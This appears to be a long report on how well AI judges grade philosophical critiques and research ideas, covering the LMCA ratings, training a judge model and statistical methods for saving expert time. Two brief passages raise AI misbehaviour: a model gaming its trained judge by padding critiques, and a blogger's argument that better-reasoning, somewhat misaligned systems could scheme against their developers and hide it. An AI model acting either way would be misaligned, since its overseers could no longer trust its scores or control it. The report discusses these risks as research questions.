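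### Whose ratings?

Emery Cooper, the first author, rated 946 of the original 951 critiques and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the later version, so a judge does well on LMCA mainly by agreeing with her. To test how far other people share her views, the group had colleagues rate some of the same critiques without seeing her scores. The table uses a distance measure that gives half its weight to the overall score and divides the rest among the other scores, with strength and centrality multiplied together.

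| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Each colleague's grades were 22% to 33% closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. GPT-5 was the best AI judge in 2025, and some of the remaining difference is noise that no judge could remove. Cooper and colleagues therefore concluded that leading models were already approaching expert performance.

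The group also made a validation set of 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, before seven or eight hours of discussion. The raters' first scores differed from the average of everyone's final scores by 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. This comparison slightly favours the people, because that average includes their own revised scores. Cooper checked her work a second time before any discussion, which reduced her scores' distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best LLM judges' verdicts during this check, but felt that they helped much less than the second look did.

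After discussion, nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Most had come from different readings of the texts or different views about how much detail a refutation needs. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still agreed closely about how strong the critique was. That supports the idea behind LMCA, but it is only one case. A proper test would have the same people also rate a set of conclusions, and compare how often they agree about conclusions with how often they agree about critiques.

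Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the view that only interference by other people can reduce someone's freedom, so poverty doesn't. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk around. Four experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The score depends on how compelling the rater finds the comparison, and that probably depends on what the rater already thinks freedom is, so judging the argument in cases like this is hardly easier than judging the conclusion.

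Background knowledge causes a similar problem. Another position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique relies on a person-affecting view, roughly that an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone, and points out that the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. A rater has to decide whether to score the critique on first impression or after considering those objections. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two approaches but didn't always agree on how.

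They suggest using positions that include more of the surrounding debate, so that raters have less to fill in. This might reduce disagreement among the raters, but it wouldn't show whether outsiders would agree with them. The raters were collaborators or people close to the project, and they may share assumptions that philosophers elsewhere would reject.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026. The other two parts contribute 20% each.

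ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, if one copy of a model gives the probability that A is true and another gives the probability that A and B are both true, the second number should never be higher than the first. The index uses 567 such constraints, which the group selected from nearly 14,000 written by models and then checked. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, in situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where it interacts with near copies of itself.

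Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The highest achievable score is estimated at about 91, because a perfect model should get 100 on ACCoRD and DTBench but only about 85 on LMCA, where the ratings are noisy (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). The leading models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Based on that trend, Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to stop distinguishing between the best models around August 2027.

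The LMCA part of the index is a better measure of how well models grade arguments than the whole index. A model can be perfectly consistent and still have poor judgement, and DTBench had little room left for improvement by August, when Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly.

According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is a correlation with the experts' average ratings, so a score of 85 means a correlation of 0.85. Unlike the ranking error, it also compares critiques of different positions. If most critiques had a single rating, the square-root rule described earlier would imply that two experts' ratings correlate at about 0.72 (0.85 squared). That is well above the 0.57 for the experts who scored the InsightPro research ideas. Arguments may be easier to judge than research ideas, but LMCA's wide range of quality, from worthless critiques to decisive ones, also makes agreement easier.

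### Grading a new critique

A fixed set of rated critiques can test judges, but a group that wants to improve models' writing has to score critiques that no expert has read. LMCA offers an inexpensive way to do this. For example, if a position already has three expert-rated critiques, one model can write a fourth and a second model can score it using the rubric, the position and the three rated critiques. Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate but don't give an error rate. They hope to add scores for models' own arguments to the index, which doesn't yet include them.

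The rated examples give the judge something close to a model answer. For the Aunt Dahlia position, they would show that experts gave almost no marks to the claim that the first premise contains an "ought", and nearly full marks to the critique of the second premise. The judge could then easily reject a new critique that made the same mistake about the first premise. Lin's experiment with exam answers suggests that this kind of help matters, because cheap judges became much more consistent when they had the official answer.

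The method will probably work less well for original objections that resemble none of the examples, which are the critiques a philosopher would most like to find. It also needs positions with a good range of rated critiques. In the 2025 version, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated critique, and many others had only weak ones, so the judge would have examples of bad critiques but not of good ones.

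### Training a judge on the ratings

Another way to use the ratings is to train a judge on them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the group did this with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model of moderate size. They asked the model to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The model assigns a probability to each digit before producing one, and the judge's score is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. This score is the same every time and takes one step of computation, whereas a judge that writes out its reasoning must be run several times to give a stable score.

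Scoring in one step also suited the available data, because LMCA has many ratings but few comments. Training a model's written reasoning would have required experts to write out good reasoning for each critique, which takes much longer than rating it.

The simplest training goal would be to make the average digit match the expert's rating. But a judge could then learn to put half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which averages 4.5, for a critique that is plainly mediocre. The group instead built a target that puts the most probability on the expert's rating and less on digits further away, following a bell curve. The loss is the cross-entropy

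L = −Σ q(d) log p(d)

where q(d) is the target probability of digit d and p(d) is the judge's. If the expert's rating corresponds to 3 and the curve has a standard deviation of one digit, the target puts 40% on 3, 24% each on 2 and 4, and 5% each on 1 and 5. The judge then loses little for answering 4 and a great deal for answering 9. This suits ratings that are themselves uncertain.

The group split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a judge on each split using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of weights added to the original model. All five judges did better on the test critiques than the untrained model. They closed about half the gap between that model and Opus 4.8 and often matched the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

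The group trained these judges for three passes over the data. On one split, it trained another judge for twelve passes and got a much larger improvement. The table shows the ranking error on held-out critiques, in English and in Mandarin translation.

| Test language | Before training | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

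Twelve passes cut the English error by just over half, even though that judge had only 262 critiques to learn from, compared with 343 for the three-pass judge. At ten minutes each, an expert could rate 262 critiques in about 44 hours. This is a large gain for little expert work, but it comes from a single split, and the other four splits might improve less.

### What the judge learned

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. The trained judge rated none that high. For 42 equally poor human-written critiques, the share rated 0.9 or higher fell from 10% to zero. With only 58 model-written examples, the true rate for such critiques could still be as high as about 5%. The trained judge's ranking error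 also improved, which wouldn't have happened if it had only marked every critique down.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026) found the same leniency in an untrained judge. In their paper, *The Counterexample Game*, one copy of a language model proposed counterexamples to a definition and another copy repaired the definition, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. Human experts and an LLM judge both rejected many of the counterexamples, but the judge accepted about twice as many as the experts did. The judge and the experts agreed moderately well on individual counterexamples. More rounds made the definitions longer but not more accurate.

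Some of the leniency in the LMCA test may arise because the group deliberately included critiques that earlier judges had overrated. Style may also contribute, since a fluent, confident critique can look better than it is. A judge can learn to distrust that style without learning anything about arguments. In LMCA, the long critiques that the group wrote itself are almost always strong and the model-written ones are mostly weak, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could score well on the dataset just by noticing such differences. Human raters could often tell that a model had written a critique, although the software hid its source.

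To test for this, the group reworded the test critiques. The trained judges kept their advantage over the untrained model, and individual scores hardly changed. The untrained model's scores were almost as stable, which suggests that fluent wording was not the main reason for its leniency, unless the reworded critiques were just as fluent. Training also lowered the scores for human-written critiques, which would not be expected if the judges had only learned to mark down the style of language models.

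Translating a text into Mandarin changes its surface more than rewording does, and the results were less clear. On two of the five splits, the judges trained for three passes did worse than the untrained model. Only one split got longer training. The three-pass judge had already beaten the untrained model in Mandarin on that split, and twelve passes cut the error much further. More training might also help on the two weaker splits, but the group did not try it.

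Neither test excludes cues that survive rewording and translation, such as a critique's length or the number and type of its objections. A harder test would use strong critiques by models and weak ones by skilled human writers, all about the same positions, so that the judge could not use authorship as a guide to quality.

### From a judge to a better writer

A more accurate judge could help people sort critiques, though the group's larger aim is to make models reason better. The obvious next step is to train a model to write critiques that the judge scores highly, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports no such experiment.

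The test results are little evidence of how well the judge would resist reward hacking. Nobody wrote the test critiques to please this judge, while a model in training would keep whatever raised its score. Under the rubric, a critique with nine bad arguments and one good one should get the same strength and centrality scores as the good argument alone. A model could therefore benefit from listing every objection it can think of, unless the judge takes enough off the overall score for errors and clutter.

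The closest experiment so far used no expert ratings. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about moral questions, with the same model as the judge. The model wrote eight answers to each question and compared all 28 pairs in both orders, treating conflicting verdicts as ties. These preferences served as the reward. According to the study's full title, the training made models "decisive but pliable". Comparing pairs in both orders couldn't correct mistakes that the model made consistently. A judge trained on expert ratings might do better, but only a similar experiment could show whether it does.

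Not everyone thinks this training is a good idea. Cooper and colleagues want models to reason better about conceptual questions because much of the work on AI risk depends on arguments that no experiment can settle. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the blogger williawa (2026) replies that current AI systems are safe largely because they are weak at this kind of reasoning. Williawa argues that today's systems are already somewhat misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their developers intended. Better conceptual reasoning could lead them to scheme, which means working out a coherent plan against their developers and hiding it. The argument for the proposal that williawa criticises is that the benefit to safety research would outweigh this risk.

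No experiment has measured either effect, so the dispute is itself a conceptual question. The objection is strongest when the judge is used to train the model that writes critiques. If a group uses the judge only to choose which critiques people read, the writing model stays the same, although the group has still built a judge with better conceptual reasoning than the model it started from.

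## How much work an imperfect grader saves

A grader can save expert time by choosing which ideas experts read, or by helping to estimate the average rating experts would give a model's ideas. These uses depend on different properties of the grader, so a grader that saves most of the work in one can save almost none in the other.

### Choosing which ideas to read

Suppose a model writes 1,000 research ideas and 20 of them are good. If a grader accepts 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, it passes on 16 good ideas and 196 bad ones. An expert who reads only the accepted ideas finds a good one about every 13 readings, compared with every 50 without the grader.

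To calculate this for any grader, let p be the share of ideas that are good, t the true-positive rate (the share of good ideas that the grader accepts) and f the false-positive rate. Accepted good ideas make up a share tp of the total, and accepted bad ones a share f(1 − p). Precision, the share of accepted ideas that are good, is then

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this formula when 2% of ideas are good and an expert spends 32 minutes on each.

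| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Ideas read per good one | Expert hours per good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | No grader | 2% | 50 | 26.7 |
| 80% | 74% | 2.2% | 46 | 24.7 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.5% | 13 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 2% | 45% | 2.2 | 1.2 |

A grader with a false-positive rate of 74%, the average in the soundness test by Ho and colleagues, is barely worth running. GPT-5.4, which had a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 35% in that test, would cut the reading roughly in half, to about 24 ideas per good one.

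Precision depends on t and f only through their ratio. Before grading, there are 49 bad ideas for every good one, and grading multiplies that number by f/t. If the grader passes 80% of good ideas (t) and 20% of bad ones (f), about 12 bad ideas remain for every good one, so an expert reads about 13 ideas per good one. Grading can never reduce the reading per good idea by more than a factor of t/f. When good ideas are rare, rejecting more bad ones usually helps more than catching the last few good ones. Raising t from 80% to 100% would reduce the 13 readings to 11, while halving f would reduce them to 7.

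A balanced test set hides the problem. If half the ideas were good, 80% of those the same grader accepted would be good. A developer who measured precision on such a set would expect similar precision on a real batch, and would be surprised to find it lower.

The grader also rejects four of the 20 good ideas. If ideas are easy to generate, the group can make up the loss by generating 250 more. A journal can't do this, because the next paper it receives doesn't replace the one it wrongly rejected. Even with generated ideas, producing more won't make up the loss if the grader rejects the most original ones every time.

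These figures optimistically assume that the expert always recognises a good idea. The machine-learning researchers in the test by Ho and colleagues accepted 58% of the proposals that conference reviewers had considered sound and 8% of the others. If such a researcher read the 212 ideas the grader accepted, and made mistakes unrelated to the grader's, about 37% of the ideas that passed both checks would be good.

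### Generating more candidates

A group could skip the expert and let the grader pick one idea by itself. In the simplest version, the model writes N candidates, the grader accepts or rejects each one, and the group develops an accepted candidate chosen at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that the chosen candidate is good:

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

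Here a = tp is the chance that a candidate is both good and accepted, and s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted. The first factor, a/s, is the grader's precision. The second, 1 − (1 − s)^N, is the chance that the grader accepts at least one candidate, since it rejects all N with probability (1 − s)^N. Adding candidates brings the second factor closer to 1 but doesn't change the first.

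| Candidates | Chance that at least one is good | Chance that the chosen one is good, f = 20% | Chance that the chosen one is good, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 6.9% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 87% | 7.5% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 7.5% | 44.9% |

With a false-positive rate of 20%, generating more than 20 candidates gains almost nothing. A batch of 1,000 nearly always contains a good idea, but the grader can't distinguish it from the bad ones it also accepts. A better grader improves the best achievable result and makes it worthwhile to generate more candidates.

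The formula treats every task as equally hard. In practice, a model fails repeatedly on the same tasks. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved competition mathematics problems in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With enough attempts, the model found a correct answer to 98% of the 128 problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

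Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found such a ceiling in programming. They used the short test suites of two benchmarks as the grader and much longer suites to check whether programs were correct. Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, however many programs they generated, because too many of those that passed the short tests were wrong.

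Extra attempts can also do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of up to 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some models it was zero. A model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so the later ones go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

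A developer also has to measure the false-positive rate again after changing the model that writes the candidates. Iyengar found that the short tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are less reliable, because weaker models also write far more wrong programs. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs, 88% of the programs that pass are correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, 97% of the programs that pass are correct.

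If a grader that gives scores accepts a larger model's wrong answers more often than a smaller model's, adjusting the cut-off can solve this. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of them accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate cut-off for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did.

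### Picking the highest score

A group can take the highest-scoring of the accepted candidates instead of choosing one at random. The result then depends on how reliable the grader's highest scores are, which is hard to infer from its overall error rates.

Suppose two graders score ideas from 1 to 10 and accept those that score 8 or more. Both accept 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, and both give a 10 to one good idea in ten. The first also gives a 10 to one bad idea in a thousand, and the second to one bad idea in twenty. If 2% of ideas are good, two-thirds of the ideas that the first grader scores 10 are good, compared with only 4% for the second. With the first grader, the top-scoring idea is good 22% of the time among 100 candidates and 64% of the time among 1,000. With the second, generating 100 candidates instead of ten lowers the chance of choosing a good idea from 6% to 4%,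 because a batch of 100 almost always includes a bad idea that scores 10.

Both patterns occur in practice. Iyengar tested a score that combined the verdicts of many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, and a single judge's verdict did better, at 46% to 49%. Neither set resembles research proposals, so a group would have to check the top scores on its own material. An expert would need to read only the few highest-scoring ideas to do this.

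### Adding more judges

If one judge makes too many mistakes, researchers can ask several and take a majority vote. This works well when the judges make mistakes independently. If nine independent judges were each right 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time.

LLM judges don't make mistakes independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected by chance.

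Kohli measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes, and if φ is 1, they count as one. Kohli's panel had a φ of 0.39, so its nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were therefore much less reliable than they looked, and were wrong 9% of the time.

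In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran a panel of 32 judges on the same kind of material and got 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The split of the panel's votes matched the split among people about as closely as the votes of two to four randomly chosen people would. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

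Both studies used sentences on which people often disagree. Judges may share fewer errors on clearer material, and they could share more or fewer errors on research ideas than on these sentences.

Extra votes can even lower precision, because a large panel's majority almost always gives the verdict that a single judge would usually give. If a randomly chosen judge accepts a bad idea 75% of the time, a large panel will accept it almost every time. Iyengar shows that, with plenty of candidates, voting lowers precision exactly when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of candidates are good. Judges always accept 90% of the good candidates and always reject the rest, so voting doesn't change how many good ones are accepted. Among the bad candidates, 60% each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a single judge, and the others each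 have a 5% chance. A single vote accepts 47% of the bad candidates and a very large panel accepts 60%, so precision drops from 56% to 50%.

With eight real judges, the effect of taking nine votes instead of one, each from a randomly chosen judge, depended on the task. On MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, the extra votes made almost no difference to how often the selected answer was right. On GPQA, they reduced false acceptances by a quarter and, with 64 candidates, raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. A group can use a small set of labelled examples to check whether extra votes help on its task before paying for nine times as many verdicts.

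### Estimating an average from a few expert ratings

Even a biased grader can help a group estimate the average expert rating for each prompt. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for combining a few reliable measurements with many predictions.

Suppose a prompt has produced 1,000 ideas. The method has four steps:

1. The grader scores all 1,000. Its average is 6.8.
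2. An expert rates 50 of the ideas, chosen at random. The expert's average is 5.1.
3. The group looks up the grader's scores for the same 50 ideas. Their average is 6.9, so the grader is 1.8 points too generous.
4. The group subtracts 1.8 from 6.8 and estimates that the expert would have given all 1,000 ideas an average of 5.0.

The expert's average of 5.1 was already a fair estimate for the whole set. The grader scored the 50 ideas the expert rated at 6.9 and the whole set at 6.8, so the 50 were probably slightly better than the rest, and the estimate should be a little lower.

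How much lower depends on how well the grader predicts the expert. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ to the adjustment:

estimate = expert's average on the sample + λ × (grader's average on everything − grader's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the four steps above, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. When automated scores are plentiful, the best λ is the correlation r between the grader's and the expert's scores, multiplied by the ratio of the expert's standard deviation to the grader's. If r is 0.59 and the expert's scores are twice as spread out as the grader's, the best λ is 1.18. Bunching in the grader's scores therefore does no harm here, because λ scales them up.

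An estimate from n expert ratings alone has variance V/n, where V is the variance of the ratings. If a grader's scores have correlation r with the expert ratings, they account for a share r² of V. Scoring the whole set with the grader removes that share of the sampling variance, leaving V(1 − r²)/n. Without the grader, the group would need 1/(1 − r²) times as many expert ratings to get an equally precise estimate.

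| Correlation with the expert | Saving factor | Ratings needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.14 | 88 |
| 0.59 | 1.5 | 65 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 44 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 19 |

The first two rows use the best correlation for a prompted judge in the study by Bao and colleagues and the correlation for GPT-6 Astra on 72 research ideas. At a correlation of 0.59, comparing ten prompts with 100 critiques each would take 109 expert hours instead of 167, a useful saving that still leaves about two-thirds of the expert time.

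Noise in the expert ratings also limits the saving. As calculated earlier, even a perfect grader's correlation with a single expert's ratings can't exceed 0.75, which gives a saving factor of only 2.3. Having three experts rate each idea would raise the correlation but triple the expert time each label takes. The factor of 5.3 is possible only where experts agree much more closely than they do about research ideas.

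The table also assumes an unlimited supply of automated scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance for a limited supply, where r² becomes r² × J/(M + J). M is the number of ideas with both an expert rating and an automated score, and J is the number with only an automated score. With 50 expert ratings and 950 further automated scores, a correlation of 0.59 still gives a factor of 1.49, but with only 50 further scores the factor is 1.21.

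The calculation by Shen and colleagues also converts the error rates of a filter into a correlation:

r² = (t − f)² × p(1 − p) / (s(1 − s))

where s is again the share that the grader accepts. Take the filter that reduced the reading from 50 ideas to 13, and suppose the group wants to estimate what share of ideas is good. Since t is 80%, f is 20% and p is 2%, r² is 0.04, and the filter reduces the number of expert ratings by only 4%. Nearly all the ideas it accepts are bad, so the number it accepts reveals little about the number of good ones. If half the ideas were good, the same filter would save 36%.

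To compare two systems, a group can apply the method to the difference between the systems' scores on the same input. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the share of expert ratings saved is then roughly the squared correlation between the grader's differences and the experts'. They confirmed the method on six sets of machine translations. It stays unbiased even if the grader favours one system's style, because the expert sample measures the grader's error for each system. A grader whose preferences ran opposite to the experts' would also save ratings, because the weight λ would be negative.

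The expert sample has to be random. If experts choose the ideas that look interesting, the correction describes only those ideas. The group must also keep the sample separate from any ratings it used to train the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found that reusing training data produced margins of error that were too small, because a grader makes smaller mistakes on items it has already seen. Margins of error can also be unreliable with very few ratings, and Gao and colleagues offer a test that compares two systems without assuming a bell curve.

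### When the grader is no better than the model

A saving factor of two may be close to the limit for testing the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider outputs that are either right or wrong and a judge that labels each one right or wrong. They prove that r² is at most one half if the judge is correct at least half the time but no more often than the model. No unbiased method of combining the judge's verdicts with a random sample of true labels can then reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

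Suppose, for example, that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 answers. The judge would be most helpful if it caught all 100 of the model's errors and wrongly rejected 100 correct answers. Half of its 200 rejections would then be false alarms, and only an expert could tell which. For this judge r² is 0.44, which gives a saving factor of 1.8. If it instead missed 50 errors and rejected 50 correct answers, the factor would be 1.25.

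The judge's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much work it saves. A judge that approved 90% of the answers at random would be right 82% of the time and would save no work.

The theorem applies to research ideas too, even though a model whose ideas are good 2% of the time is unlikely to be more accurate than its judge. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" changes neither the judge's accuracy nor the correlation, so the limit also holds when the judge is right no more often than ideas are bad. A grader of these ideas therefore has to be right more than 98% of the time to save more than half the expert labels, which means making fewer mistakes than a grader that rejects everything. The filter with a false-positive rate of 2% just misses this standard, with an accuracy of 97.6% and a saving factor of 1.5.

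Dorner and colleagues checked the best possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU, the saving was often far below a factor of two.

The limit depends on assumptions, some of which are easy to avoid. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to four. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. The theorem also covers only unbiased methods and simple random samples. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which they estimate from the labelled data. This reduced the mean squared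 error of their estimates by up to about 9%. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

Many research ideas also aren't simply right or wrong. Dorner and colleagues let the judge give a graded score and find a similar limit for prediction-powered inference, but their proof still assumes that the true label is binary. The factor of 1/(1 − r²) still holds for expert ratings on a scale, but there is no general reason for it to stay below two.

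### Dividing a fixed budget of expert hours

Suppose a group has 100 expert hours, enough to read 187 proposals at 32 minutes each, and a model that can write as many proposals as needed. If the group only wants good ideas, the experts should read proposals that the grader accepted. If the grader accepts 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, they would find about 14 good ideas, compared with about four by reading at random.

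The group can't be sure of those rates without checking. When good ideas are rare, the false-positive rate is almost the same as the share of proposals the grader accepts, so estimating it takes no expert time. The true-positive rate is harder to estimate, because 187 random proposals would include only about four good ones. A check that takes less expert time is to mix in proposals from unpublished projects that later succeeded and count how many the grader accepts. Twenty such proposals would give only a rough estimate, since 16 acceptances are compatible with a true-positive rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. The added proposals would also need to resemble the model's in style and detail, or the grader might accept them because of those differences rather than their quality.

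To estimate an average, the experts should read as many different proposals as possible. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.57, the average from two experts rating each of 50 proposals has a variance 57% larger than the average from one expert rating each of 100. A second reading is more useful for the few finalists, where an error about a single proposal has serious consequences.

The group can also use the grader to spread the expert readings evenly across the range of scores. It could sort 1,000 proposals by score, divide them into ten bins and have experts read the same share of each. The estimate is the average of the bins' expert ratings, weighted by the size of each bin. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. When they used ten bins, adding the best fixed correction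 of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Sorting already uses most of the information in the scores, and it requires no fitted weight.

Reading more from some groups than others had less predictable results. It reduced the error when the grader's scores showed where expert ratings varied most, but increased it when the grader was confident and the experts' ratings still varied. More accurate averages also didn't always make it easier to identify the best system.

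How much a grader saves also depends on its price. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for splitting a budget between cheap scores and expensive labels. The share spent on labels should equal the share of the remaining uncertainty that comes from having too few of them. In the paper's experiment, which used GPT-5 in place of an expert, 50 expensive labels for 1,000 prompts took about 44% of the budget, but having so few labels caused about 90% of the uncertainty. By this rule, the study should have bought more labels.

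Suppose an expert review of a research proposal costs $25 and the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.59 with the expert's. If an automated score costs 10 cents, the best plan is to have the grader score about 12 proposals for every one that an expert reads. More than 95% of the money still goes to experts, and the total cost for a given precision falls by 29%. If a score costs $3, as a ScholarEval evaluation can, the grader doesn't save money, and the group should spend the whole budget on experts. A $3 score could still be well worth buying to choose which proposals to read.

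A group that wants to find good ideas and also estimate how many there are can read a larger share of the proposals the grader accepted than of those it rejected, then use weights to correct for the difference. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for deciding when to get the expensive rating for an item. With 1,000 proposals, 20 of them good, the experts might read 148 of the 212 that the grader accepted and 39 of the 788 that it rejected. They would find about 11 good ideas among the accepted proposals. Each rejected proposal they read would represent about 20 rejected proposals, so finding one good idea there would add 20 to the estimated total. About four times in five, they would find no good ideas among the rejected proposals, and the estimate would be around 16. Otherwise, it would usually be around 36.

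## What a reliable score makes possible

So far, graders have mainly saved experts some reading. When a score is reliable enough to use without an expert, agents can also check it after every attempt to decide what to try next.

### Filtering, searching and training

A nearly perfect score makes it possible to find a single good idea among thousands of candidates, whereas generating more candidates soon stops helping if the grader accepts many bad ones. Filtering still can't find anything better than the best candidate the model writes.

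Repeated improvement can go further than separate attempts, because each attempt builds on an earlier one. Suppose one change in ten makes a program 1% faster and the others do nothing. A thousand separate attempts, each making one change to the original program, would gain only 1%. An agent that kept every improvement and built on it would find about 100 in a thousand attempts, and the program would become 2.7 times as fast. To do this, the agent needs a score precise enough to detect a 1% gain.

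AlphaEvolve searches in this way, and so do agents that the company Prime Intellect ran on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in as few steps as possible. The score is the number of steps, and even this simple measure depends on how much evidence is required. The contest had accepted the starting method at 3,250 steps, but the method needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own check. Most of the changes that worked were to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights.

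A group can also train the model on the score, so that later attempts come from a better model. TTT-Discover, a system from January 2026, does this while working on a single problem. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the system improved a piece of graphics-chip code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task found the system's strategy similar to that of the best human entrants, "but executed better".

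### Nine agents and one number

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents carry out a whole research project with a score to guide them. They chose the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They see it as a small-scale version of the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people.

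In the main task, a small model labelled pairs of chatbot replies by which one people would prefer, and made many mistakes. A larger model then had to learn the task from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

score = (student − teacher) / (best possible student − teacher)

The best possible student is the larger model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible student is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 70% scores 0.5.

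Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, and their best method scored 0.97. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models, shared their findings and code, and submitted predictions to a separate server that returned a score. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. It helped that the models were small enough to train in under two hours, which kept experiments fast.

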